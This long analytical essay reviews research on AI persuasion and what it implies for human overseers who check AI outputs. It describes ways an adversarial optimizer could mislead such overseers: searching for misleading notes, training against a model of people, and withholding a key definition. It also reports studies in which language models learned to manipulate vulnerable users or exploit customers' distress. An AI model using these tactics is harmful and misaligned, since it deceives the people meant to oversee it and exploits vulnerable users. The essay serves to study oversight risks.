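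Hackenburg and colleagues report in unusual detail how much persuaders differ. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the coached debaters twice. None exceeded the AI systems' average, which was 13.9 points for the first two experiments. The highest human estimate was 9.9 points. The researchers then fitted a bell curve to each class of persuader and estimated that a new recruit in any class would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI systems.

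The elite debaters averaged 8.3 points, and the fitted curve assumes a standard deviation of 0.7 between individual debaters. If the curve holds at the extremes, the best of 1,000 such debaters would average about 10.6 points and the best of a million about 11.7. On these assumptions, even an enormous search would find a debater only a few points above the elite average and still below the AI systems.

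But the AI systems reached 13.9 without any search among a million candidates. From the human results alone, such a persuader would have seemed practically impossible. Those results were sound, but they described people who type at human speed, a limit the AI systems didn't have. Similarly, the spread among 49 professionally made advertisements supports a forecast about a fiftieth made the same way, but not about text produced by a process designed to find a reader's weak points.

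All of these curves also show differences between persuaders, each averaged over everyone he talked to, rather than differences between the people being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues do report how far the AI systems outperformed human persuaders in various groups of participants. The lead was significant in 45 of 49 groups and larger among people who began by disagreeing. Someone who is persuadable for reasons unrelated to how the 49 groups were defined would not show up in these results.

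One figure in the paper comes closer to a failure rate, though still for a fixed strategy. Of the participants who opposed a proposal before talking to an AI system, 48% supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% for the various classes of human persuader. Nearly half of the opponents therefore changed sides, even though the average effect was a moderate-sounding 13 points. Some of them will have started just short of the midpoint, and some would have crossed it after any conversation, so the 48% overstates the effect of the persuasion.

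In the first three experiments, 4,055 participants held 16,088 conversations, or about four each, usually on different issues. An analyst could use these data to check how far the people persuaded on one issue overlapped with those persuaded on another, but the paper's main text doesn't include this analysis. It would still compare reactions to different issues, whereas the per-person worst-case rate concerns different strategies aimed at the same answer.

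### The case that people resist persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most people think. He argues that they check what they hear against what they already believe and what they know about the speaker, so most attempts at mass persuasion fail. The studies of campaigns and advertising fit this view well.

Tadepalli accepts that the best AI systems out-persuade the best humans in experiments. But he argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. His essay is subtitled "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also thinks that being persuasive is easy and getting people's attention is difficult. He cites an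 estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That would be a useful but not revolutionary saving for a campaign.

AI persuasion may have little visible effect in a campaign because few messages lead to a conversation. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a consultant says that his firm sent over 3 million text messages during the 2026 American midterm campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and AI systems. That is about 12 conversations per 1,000 messages. If every conversation moved the voter by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average effect per message sent would be about 0.15 points, too small for most field studies to detect. The lack of visible effects is therefore roughly what one would expect even if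 the experimental results carry over in full, and it is only weak evidence that people resist persuasion once they are in a conversation.

An adversary doesn't have to win an overseer's attention, because the overseer's job is to read the text. The main reason Simon and Tadepalli give for staying calm therefore doesn't apply to overseers, though neither was writing about them.

Inattention can't explain Kalla and Broockman's result, because their canvassers did reach voters and still had no effect. They attribute the result to party loyalty and weeks of exposure to both sides. Neither applies to a leaf reader deciding whether a contract requires the supplier to give notice. In that respect she is more like a voter facing a ballot measure, where campaign contact did have an effect. She also has some advantages over that voter, because her question has a correct answer, the sentence is in front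 of her, and her employer can train her to be suspicious.

Mercier's account fits her less well than it fits most people, because the vigilance he describes depends on having beliefs to check a claim against. Splitting a question into tiny pieces removes much of that background, which is close to Wei Dai's objection to the impoverished overseer.

The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that messages professionals write for a mass audience rarely change political choices people have already settled, and that highly effective messages can't be very common among them. This is relevant to how often an overseer would fail by accident when reading text that nobody had selected to mislead her.

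### The case that capable AI could be extremely persuasive

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues against thinking of an AI system as a salesman. It describes a politician whose AI assistant has been right about almost everything, including an infrastructure problem that he ignored, with serious consequences. The assistant then tells him that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. A think tank report, his chief of staff and many letters from constituents all agree, but they all trace back to the same AI system. When he asks for opposing evidence, the assistant shows him the weakest counterarguments. The politician isn't foolish. Trusting the assistant has served him well, and he has no particular reason to check this claim.

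*Artificial Influence* (2023) lists several advantages AI systems have in persuasion. They can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, they never tire, and they can take on a role, such as that of a mental health professional, that leads people to trust them more than they should.

The experiments with debaters and canvassers show that AI systems can beat very good human persuaders. They are often taken as support for this view, but they didn't test the mechanism in either essay. The persuaders were strangers with no record of being right. Each AI system followed instructions, mostly to supply information, and participants could judge every claim without depending on the system for anything else. If the politician's trust makes him vulnerable, conversations with strangers can't show how vulnerable he is, and the figure could be much higher than 13 points or, for a suspicious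 reader, lower.

The result about message length also makes it harder to generalize from these experiments to an overseer. The AI systems' lead disappeared when they had to write about 55 words at a time. Even then, they wrote around 350 words in total over six turns or so, far more than a leaf reader would see if her whole task were one sentence and a short note. The data don't suggest that AI systems are more persuasive than people in so few words, which is encouraging for Christiano's approach of splitting questions up. However, the restricted AI systems matched coached debaters, who moved people by almost 10 points, and the researchers had not searched for the most misleading possible 55-word message.

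The pessimistic essay predicts that AI systems will persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", such as an adviser's disloyalty, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. The more of a leaf question's answer the reader can verify herself, the less the argument applies. The notice sentence falls between the two cases. She can read that the supplier "shall give Notice", and an argument is unlikely to make her misread those words. But she has to take on trust what "Notice" means elsewhere in the contract, so her position is closer to that of the politician judging an adviser's loyalty.

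The 48% who changed sides is also not an estimate of the share of overseers an AI system could corrupt. Participants were giving opinions on policy, and coming to support a proposal after hearing arguments for it isn't necessarily an error. They also had no reason to be on guard. A careful reader answering a factual question might be much harder to mislead, or easier if the adversary can withhold the one fact she needs.

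A successful experiment can establish a lower limit on the per-person worst-case rate, as the 48% does for participants who began as opponents. That limit applies to paid British volunteers and policy opinions, and it doesn't carry over to contract clauses and trained overseers. No average in this literature yields an upper limit. Even if every advertisement ever broadcast were shown to have an effect of exactly zero, we still wouldn't know how a reader would respond to a message that no campaign had thought to write.

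## Fixed messages and messages improved by search

One way to find a message that no campaign has thought of is to try many and keep the ones that work. In most of the advertising and canvassing experiments, researchers never changed the messages in response to the results. An adversary who can see results would send a message, observe whether the reader gave the answer he wanted, drop what failed, and send variations on what succeeded. This is adaptive search, and any process that does it, including a computer program that learns from rewards, is an optimizer.

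### Picking the best of n messages

Suppose the adversary has a large supply of misleading notes to attach to the notice sentence. Of these, 90% mislead 2% of readers, 9% mislead 10% of readers, and 1% mislead 30% of readers. A study of notes picked at random would report an average failure rate of 3%. If the adversary tries n notes and can tell exactly how well each works, the best of them misleads a much larger share of readers.

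| Notes tried | Expected failure rate under the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 30.0% |

With ten notes, he has a 9.6% chance of holding at least one of the strongest kind and a 55.6% chance that his best is of the middle kind. The expected rate is 0.096 × 30% + 0.556 × 10% + 0.349 × 2%, or 9.1%. After about 300 notes, the chance that he has missed the strongest kind is only 5%, and further draws barely raise the expected rate. To get past 30%, he needs notes that his supply doesn't contain, which is why an optimizer writes new variations on its most successful notes.

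In practice, he has to estimate each note's success rate from a limited number of readers. Showing each of 100 notes to 100 readers takes 10,000 trials. He can avoid most of these trials by first showing each note to 20 readers and dropping any that misleads fewer than three. On average, four or five notes remain, and a note of the strongest kind passes 96% of the time. Testing the remaining notes on 100 readers each brings the total to about 2,450 trials.

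The top-scoring note's measured success rate also tends to overstate how well it works. Suppose that each of the 100 notes misleads 5% of readers, and each is tested on a different 100 readers. Some notes will score higher than others by luck, and the top scorer will on average have misled about 11 of its 100 readers. An experimenter who reported 11% as the best-strategy rate would more than double the true figure, since the same note would mislead only about 5 of the next 100 readers on average. A trustworthy figure has to come from readers whose responses weren't used to choose the note. The adversary can make the same mistake and keep a note that was merely lucky.

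### Training an adversary on a model of people

Testing messages on real readers is slow and expensive, so the adversary would do better to practise on an imitation of the overseer. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) took this approach in three simple games.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a small neural network to records of people playing each game under ordinary conditions, so that it predicted a player's next choice from earlier choices and outcomes. They then froze this network and used it as a simulated player. A second program, the adversary, played against it for hundreds of thousands of training steps and earned a reward whenever the simulated player behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, new people played against the trained adversary. The researchers considered it unfeasible to train the adversary on people directly, because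 people take time to respond and training needs so many examples.

| Game | People whose play the model was fitted to | New people tested | What limited the adversary | Result with new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Exactly 25 rewards for each square | 70% of choices went to the target square |
| Pressing a key for common shapes only | 770 | 139 | Could change only the order of the shapes | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 in random order |
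| Investing money with a partner | 232 | 209 | Could repay only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | Higher earnings than a partner who repaid at random |

In the first game, a player picks the left or right square and sees a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each pick, the adversary decides whether each square will pay. It must place 25 rewards on each square by the end, so it can't always reward the same one. A player who picked at random would find the squares equally good, yet people chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time.

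The adversary managed this by controlling which rewards people saw. It placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square, so the player missed most of them. It opened with a run of rewards on the target, gave fewer once the player had settled there, and added a few more if the player switched away. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get a sad face and go back to the target. The adversary put a reward on the other square just as they left it.

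These tactics depended on an accurate model of human habits. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm. It steered the algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time, but the model fitted to people only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the model of people steered the algorithm to the target only 55.2% of the time. *Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of two such games, replaces the fitted networks with much smaller ones that researchers can inspect. The version of the paper with the narrower claim finds that in the game with two squares, only the response to unrewarded choices shifted significantly.

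The adversary had much less control and information in the second game. Over 350 rounds, players had to press the space bar for common shapes and hold back for rare ones, which appeared in 10% of rounds. The adversary could only decide when the rare shapes would appear, and it received no information about the individual player. It put more of them late in the game, when people made more mistakes, and caused about 23% more errors than a random order. Dezfouli and colleagues had dropped players who made 32 or more errors, so the result describes fairly attentive people.

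In each of the third game's ten rounds, the player receives 20 units of money and sends some to a partner. The experimenter triples this amount, and the partner returns as much as it likes. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible behaved much like a confidence trickster. It repaid generously at first, returning up to 75% when a player had invested little, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, played against 155 people and left a smaller gap than random repayment did, so the same method can also steer people towards outcomes they might welcome.

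The adversary was less effective against real players than against the simulated one. In the game with two squares, it drew 76.4% of simulated choices and 70% of real ones, keeping about three-quarters of its gain over an even split. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups of people may explain part of the gap. More generally, they note that a model fitted to ordinary play may predict badly in the unusual situations an adversary creates. They propose testing the adversary on people, refitting the model to the new data and repeating until the adversary succeeds. Their experiments went through this cycle once.

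None of these results is the kind of failure rate that matters for an overseer. The 70% is a share of choices averaged over people, so it could come from everyone leaning towards the target or from some players picking it nearly every time while others ignored it. The players' choices also weren't exactly mistakes, because most players saw more rewards from the target square and responded sensibly to that evidence.

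That is also where the game most resembles reading text, since an adversary who withholds the contract's definition of "Notice" chooses what evidence the reader gets. The method carries over too, at least in principle, because iterated amplification trains a model to imitate its overseer, and that model could serve as the simulated player.

In other respects, the games are far simpler than reading. In the game with two squares, the adversary had four possible moves per turn, and a fitted network with ten units was enough to predict people usefully. Even a ten-word note can take an enormous number of forms, and predicting its effect requires a model of how a person will understand and check it. The players had no argument to examine and no warning that anyone was steering them. They also had little at stake, since they earned 40 cents for taking part and a cent per smiling face. They couldn't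 find out whether the square they had ignored would have paid, while a leaf reader who doubts a note can reread the sentence.

### Small changes to images

Experiments on vision give the clearest evidence that people can withstand random changes and still be vulnerable to changes found by an optimizer. Researchers have known for years that a tiny, calculated change to a picture can make an image-recognition program call a bear a truck, while people still see a bear. They usually concluded that people don't have this weakness.

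Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this conclusion with image-recognition networks that had been trained on altered images to resist small changes. They chose these networks because they seem to respond to images more as people do than ordinary networks do. For each picture, a program calculated the change, within a fixed size limit, that would most disrupt the network's answer. At the largest size in the main experiments, the change averaged about 8% of the full range of each colour value. Random changes of that size don't affect what people report seeing.

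The pictures appeared for a fifth of a second, and 119 people recruited online then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. When the resistant network had guided the changes, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. Changes of the same size guided by an ordinary network had very little effect. When the program aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference to the disruption.

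The program searched only for ways to change the network's answer, without using data on how people responded to its images, and many of the changes it found also changed people's answers. Gaziv and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because a network that modelled human vision better might find more. They also don't know which effective changes work on everyone and which work only on some people. Their results pool answers from different people, so the overlap problem that separates the best-strategy rate from the per-person worst-case rate also arises for images.

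A second study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), used smaller changes and found a much weaker effect. People saw two altered versions of one picture, with no time limit. In one experiment, an optimizer had changed the first version to make networks more likely to classify it as, say, a cat. The other version contained the same change flipped left to right, which keeps its size but spoils its fit with the picture. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments of this general kind, and were asked which version looked more like a cat. They chose the one the networks favoured a few percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest change, two steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels, they chose it 52% of the time in one experiment. A neural network not used to design the change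 favoured the same version 85.3% of the time.

Differences between the experiments help to explain the gap. Veerabadran and colleagues limited each colour value to a change of at most 16 steps, about 6% of the range, which isn't far below Gaziv's average. But they used networks without the special training, gave people as long as they wanted, and measured whether people leaned towards one of two nearly identical pictures. When asked to name a single altered picture, people made relatively few mistakes even with the largest changes. The study establishes that very subtle changes can influence people in a chosen direction, but not that they can make a careful person misidentify what she sees.

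*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* cast doubt on earlier claims of this kind. It tested whether the agreement between people and networks depended on the choices that experimenters offered, and concluded that the agreement was weak and varied with the pictures and the design. An experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues partly meets this objection. They showed people the same pair of pictures, one altered towards a cat and the other towards a truck, and sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's answers changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture.

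### Why the image results may not hold for text

A program can change every colour value in a picture very slightly and calculate which changes help most. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so a program searching through text has to test one wording after another, which is harder but still possible.

It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a text. Replacing "shall" with "may" in the notice sentence changes only one word, but it also changes the right answer, so a reader would then be correct to say that the supplier had no duty to tell the customer. Some of the altered images may have the same problem. If the program has added faint features of a dog to a picture of a frog, "dog" might be a reasonable answer after a fifth of a second. The attacks that matter for an overseer are those that leave the right answer unchanged.

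Recognizing an animal at a glance also involves little deliberate reasoning, whereas someone reading a leaflet may have several minutes to think. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether such changes to an image can affect judgments that aren't about physical appearance, for example by making a politician's photograph look more trustworthy.

The success of the image attacks also depended heavily on which network guided the search. With the same procedure and size limit, an ordinary network produced almost no effect, while a resistant one produced a 90% effect. A text attack would need a language model that predicts readers' errors at least as well as the resistant network predicts what people see. Dezfouli and colleagues had such a model for games, but neither image study addresses whether one exists for reading.

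The images nevertheless raise a serious objection to Christiano's proposed test of a careful overseer with the equivalent of 100 million random questions. Anyone who had tested human vision with random changes of the size Gaziv and colleagues used would have found no effect and concluded that people were safe. Christiano's test includes a little deliberate selection, but far less than an optimizer with a good model of the person could apply.

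The program could adjust all 150,528 colour values in each picture at once. In Christiano's scheme, an optimizer has far less to adjust in a leaf question of seven or eight words, even with a short added note. If vulnerability to search depends on how much the search can change, giving each overseer less to read should reduce it considerably.

### Language models that select their replies

The closest experiments to a search over persuasive text are in the 2025 study of conversational AI by Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared 19 language models and tried to make some of them more persuasive. Their method resembled the choice among n notes. They trained a reward model to estimate how much a given reply would change a person's mind, using 56,283 conversations from the earlier part of the research in which people had rated their opinions before and after. At each turn, the persuading model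 wrote at least 12 possible replies, or 20 in a later experiment, and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

The results below, from the July 2025 preprint, are the number of points each change added to the average shift in opinion on a 0-to-100 scale. A typical conversation moved people by 9.4 points.

| What the researchers changed | Extra shift (points) |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one of similar size | 3.5 |
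| Reward model choosing the replies of openly available models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the individual | 0.4 |
| Further training on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |

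The reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest open model it was tried on, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the earlier version of GPT-4o. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, stresses in her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) that such training brought small, open models up to the level of the most advanced ones. An adversary wouldn't need a leading lab's resources, and the safeguards labs build into their own models wouldn't stop him.

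Selection helped the commercial models much less, and in one of the two experiments it didn't help at all. Hackenburg and colleagues think that these models may write replies that are too similar for the choice between them to matter. The researchers also selected only among replies written under one instruction. Twenty replies that all tell stories give the reward model less to choose from than a mixture of stories, statistics and appeals to values. They therefore think their gains from the reward model are probably a lower bound.

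The procedure nominally applies a lot of selection. Conversations average seven turns, and choosing the best of 12 replies at each turn amounts to picking one path out of about 36 million. In Christiano's measure, that is about 25 bits, close to the 27 bits that correspond to his 100 million questions. The 2.3-point gain reflects how loosely the reward model's scores track real persuasion and how little the candidate replies differed. A better predictor working on more varied replies could produce a larger gain with the same number of bits.

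The more persuasive versions were usually less accurate. Across all conversations, a fact-checking program rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The later version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the earlier one but 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Its claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points.

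The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large open model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. As in the contests with debaters, persuasion increased with the number of claims, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong. Using software to remove false statements to protect readers would leave most of the persuasive effect in place, since most of what the models said was true.

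Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a persuader would achieve if it combined the best of everything they tried. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, instruction and selection method would move people most, then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They made each prediction without using that conversation's outcome, so that chance results would not inflate the estimate. The 500 conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, 69% more than the typical conversation, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

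Selection therefore raised the average by about two-thirds. In the earlier text example, 100 candidates raised the rate from 3% to 22.7%, but the notes were invented to include a few very strong ones. The comparison suggests that the combinations of models and instructions in this study had no such outliers, at least for moving average opinion on British policy. It does not rule out replies that would strongly affect particular people, because the reward model learned from changes in opinion one conversation at a time and personal details helped it little.

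### Models trained on users' approval

Companies increasingly train language models on signs of user approval, such as a thumbs-up. This training is also a search with feedback, and it can produce manipulation even if nobody intends it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users when that led to better feedback.

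In one set of experiments where only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models also learned to recognize and manipulate those users while treating everybody else properly. A check of average behaviour would easily miss this. If the model behaves normally with the other 98%, its average effect can't exceed 2 percentage points, even if it succeeds with every vulnerable user. A reviewer who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and one who reads 100 still has a 13% chance.

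The users were programs, so the experiment shows what an optimizer will learn to do but doesn't measure how many real people are vulnerable or how badly they would be misled. Gausen makes the same point about tests with simulated users in general. They can reveal whether a model tries to influence people, but only experiments on people can measure the effect, which depends on the person, the length of contact and the circumstances.

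Commercial assistants can treat vulnerable customers differently without being trained to do so. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the models would not otherwise have recommended, and collected 619,600 replies. Fourteen models followed the instruction, while the other, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the option in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used a customer's stated distress or shortage of money as a reason to take the option. The study did not search for the most effective replies, and no customers read them. But the results suggest that an optimizer wouldn't have to discover the tactic of exploiting a disclosed weakness, since most of the models already used it when told to steer customers towards an option.

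### Distance from a strong optimizer

A strong optimizer would try to get people to answer checkable questions wrongly. It would test its messages on real people, use the results to write better ones, and repeat this many times. Each of these studies did part of this. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted one model of people and trained one adversary, but didn't repeat the process. Gaziv and colleagues searched thoroughly but used no human feedback. Hackenburg and colleagues collected feedback from people but used it only once, to train a reward model for opinions on policy. Williams and Carroll's optimizer kept learning from feedback, but the users were simulated.

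Their results are best read as showing what a modest search can do. A strong search might do little better. The reward model added only 0.6 points to the commercial models, which had already been heavily trained, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication set hard limits on how far people can be persuaded. Alternatively, most people might have weaknesses that weak searches miss, as turned out to be true with images. Researchers who had altered pictures only at random, or with ordinary networks as guides, had good reason to think that people were immune to changes of that size.

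The overseer's task gives some support to each possibility. She can check much of her answer against the text, which limits how much any search can gain. But a factual task also gives an optimizer a clearer signal than an opinion task does, because each trial shows whether the reader was right or wrong. When the goal is to change an opinion, a trial shows only that a rating moved, say from 40 to 47, and some of that change is noise.

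Money and time explain some of the gap between these studies and a strong optimizer. The persuasion study used more than 91,000 conversations averaging nine minutes, or about 13,700 hours of people's time, for a single round of improvement. The cost is already lower for businesses that hold such conversations as part of their work. The campaign firm that texted American voters in 2026 held over 35,000 conversations, and it could start a search just by recording how each one ended.

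## Single conversations and repeated contact

Most participants in persuasion experiments talk with an AI system only once, as voters usually do with a campaign's system, but an overseer might work with the same system every day for months. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that nearly all experiments measured opinions immediately after persuasion, and that follow-ups were rare because researchers prioritized tight experimental control. Follow-ups also lose participants. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the 4,055 people who had debated policy with AI systems and human persuaders, 2,782 responded.

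A single session is too short for an overseer to develop the kind of trust the politician had in his AI assistant, and it gives an adversary little chance to learn what she finds convincing. She may also tire over repeated sessions. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that multitasking and a heavy mental load make people much worse at spotting deceptive emails. Trust, the adversary's knowledge and fatigue would make later sessions riskier than a one-session study suggests, but the overseer may also learn to recognize the adversary's tricks, which would make later sessions safer.

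### Two ways fifty sessions can add up

Suppose an experiment finds that an adversary misleads 2% of people in one session. If everyone has a 2% chance of being misled in every session, and the sessions are independent, the adversary will mislead 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of people at least once in 50 sessions. But 95% of people might instead be immune, while the other 5% are misled in 40% of sessions. The single-session rate would still be 2% (0.05 × 0.4), but the share of people misled at least once would never exceed 5%, however many sessions there were.

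| | Everyone equally at risk | Only 5% of people susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Fail in a single session | 2% | 2% |
| Fail at least once in 10 sessions | 18% | 5% |
| Fail at least once in 50 sessions | 64% | 5% |
| Fail at least twice in 10 sessions | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Chance that someone who has just failed fails again next time | 2% | 40% |

A one-session experiment can't distinguish these models, but records of the same people over two or more sessions can, because the models predict different rates of repeat failure. If 10,000 people each had two sessions, about 4 would fail both times under the equal-risk model and about 80 under the other.

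Most real groups probably fall between the two. If p is one person's chance of being misled per session and n is the number of sessions, the share misled at least once is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)ⁿ across people. For a given average p, this share is largest when everyone has the same p, so a steady average risk of 2% would mislead at most 64% of people over 50 sessions. The risk may change with repeated contact, though. Starting from 2% for everyone, 50 sessions would mislead 90% of people if growing trust added 0.1 percentage points to the risk after each session, and 32% if experience halved it after every ten sessions.

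The 5% ceiling is the per-person worst-case rate for the strategies the adversary uses, so it can rise if he keeps inventing new ones.

### Repeated phishing tests

Persuasion research has few records of the same people facing many attempts, but corporate security departments have plenty, because they send staff fake phishing emails and log who clicks.

In the experiment reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company sent eight different fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, with 32.1% of employees clicking at least once and 9.8% at least twice. If everyone had been equally likely to click on every email, 37% would have clicked at least once and 7% at least twice, so some people were more susceptible than others.

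Part of that difference arose because the experiment varied the warnings on the emails. A third of the employees saw no warning and clicked on about 10% of the emails. The rest saw a short or detailed warning and clicked on 3% to 4%. If the click rate varies between the thirds but not within them, the predictions become 35% and 8%. The results are therefore much closer to the equal-risk model than to one with a small susceptible group, and any ceiling on susceptibility to these emails must be at least 32%.

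A second experiment shows larger differences between people. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten campaigns of ordinary fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organization over eight months. According to the trade publication HR Dive, 10% had clicked on a link in the first month. SC Media UK's *Research*, a news report on the same experiment, puts the share at 56% by the end, with more than a quarter of staff failing at least twice and nearly 10% at least three times. One person failed all ten tests. If all employees had been equally likely to fail each test, about 18% would have failed at least twice and about 4% at least three times.

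A third set of records gives the chance of failing again, the last row of the table above. Hydari and colleagues studied 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees had a 20.04% chance of clicking on a fake email if they had clicked on the previous one, compared with 9.25% if they had ignored it. The two figures would be the same if all employees were equally at risk, and the second would be close to zero if only a small group were susceptible.

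Clicking might also change people, for example by teaching them that nothing bad happens. Hydari and colleagues tried to separate this effect from stable differences between employees. They estimated that a click raises the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and concluded that stable differences explain most repeat clicking. The lower estimate fits that conclusion better, since 7.1 points would be about two-thirds of the raw gap.

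People in these records show little sign of learning to resist simply by failing. In the 15-month experiment, half the employees went to a training page whenever they fell for an email. They clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and more of them clicked repeatedly. HR Dive reports that this kind of training cut the likelihood of clicking by only 2% in the healthcare experiment. The warnings attached to individual emails cut clicks by about two-thirds.

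An employee skimming her inbox is less careful than someone asked only to judge one sentence, and a click is not a considered judgment. But nobody had improved these emails by search or tailored them to individuals, and eight of them, each with a success rate below 6%, were still enough to catch a third of a workforce.

### How long a change of mind lasts

How much persuasion builds up over repeated sessions depends partly on how quickly each session's effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after their 2025 experiments with 19 language models, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the later comparison with debaters and canvassers, after a median gap of ten months, 14% of the AI systems' effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. Larger initial effects did not fade faster. Hackenburg and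 colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people accept an AI system's long, rapid messages only because they have no time to think of objections. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up analysis.

Effects on behaviour did not last as well. About 4.5 months after the charity experiment, participants received another £1 and could donate any part of it. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

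If each conversation moves someone by d points and a share r of the shift survives until the next one, the total climbs towards d / (1 − r). With 10 points per conversation and 40% surviving a month, the total from monthly conversations would level off at about 17 points. If the decay were steady, about 80% would survive a week, and the total from weekly conversations would level off near 50 points. Steady decay and a constant effect per conversation are both doubtful assumptions. Steady decay at that rate would leave almost nothing after ten months, whereas 14% remained, and a person who has already moved 30 points may have little further to go. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

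Two smaller studies found no fading over two weeks:

- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot that argued for particular moral judgments with a neutral one, in about 50 people. On an index of how far people moved in the intended direction, the gap between the two was 0.107 straight away and 0.128 two weeks later. The later result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), after the removal of two outliers.
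- *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used a conversation meant to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was 0.187 points both immediately and after 14 days.

A longer-lasting effect appeared in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), where patients could use a chatbot for a doctor's visit through a link that expired afterwards. Three to six months later, this access still affected the diagnostic tests they received, although their doctors' general practice had not changed. Patients may have kept consulting other AI tools, or the one exposure may have changed what they asked doctors for. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and anyone trying to trace an overseer's mistake to a conversation months earlier would face the same problem.

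### Chatbot use over several weeks

Gausen says influence accumulates with time and can increase with repeated exposure. Her main evidence is a trial by colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025). The trial recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to it once and answered further questions about a month later.

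The chatbot was Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model. The researchers adjusted its internal activity along one direction, called a steering vector, to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five steering settings, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

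Some effects appeared only with repeated contact. After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions of the chatbot scored 5.8 points higher on a 0-to-100 scale for intending to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to the colder ones. They also scored 4.9 points higher on a scale for believing that AI systems are really conscious. Among people who had only one session, the differences a month later were 1.3 and 0.9 points, neither distinguishable from zero. A one-session study would therefore have missed both effects.

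Liking and attachment moved in opposite directions. In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Sadness when the week's conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. People can therefore grow bored with an AI system while becoming more attached to it, so an overseer's declining enthusiasm for her assistant would not show that it had less influence over her.

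Kirk and colleagues also found that 23.0% of individuals showed a pattern suggesting dependency, in which a person liked the chatbot less over time but was sadder to stop. This result is weaker than it sounds, because sorting people by whether two measures rise or fall makes four groups, and random changes in two unrelated measures would put roughly a quarter of people in each. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, there was one more for every 11 people.

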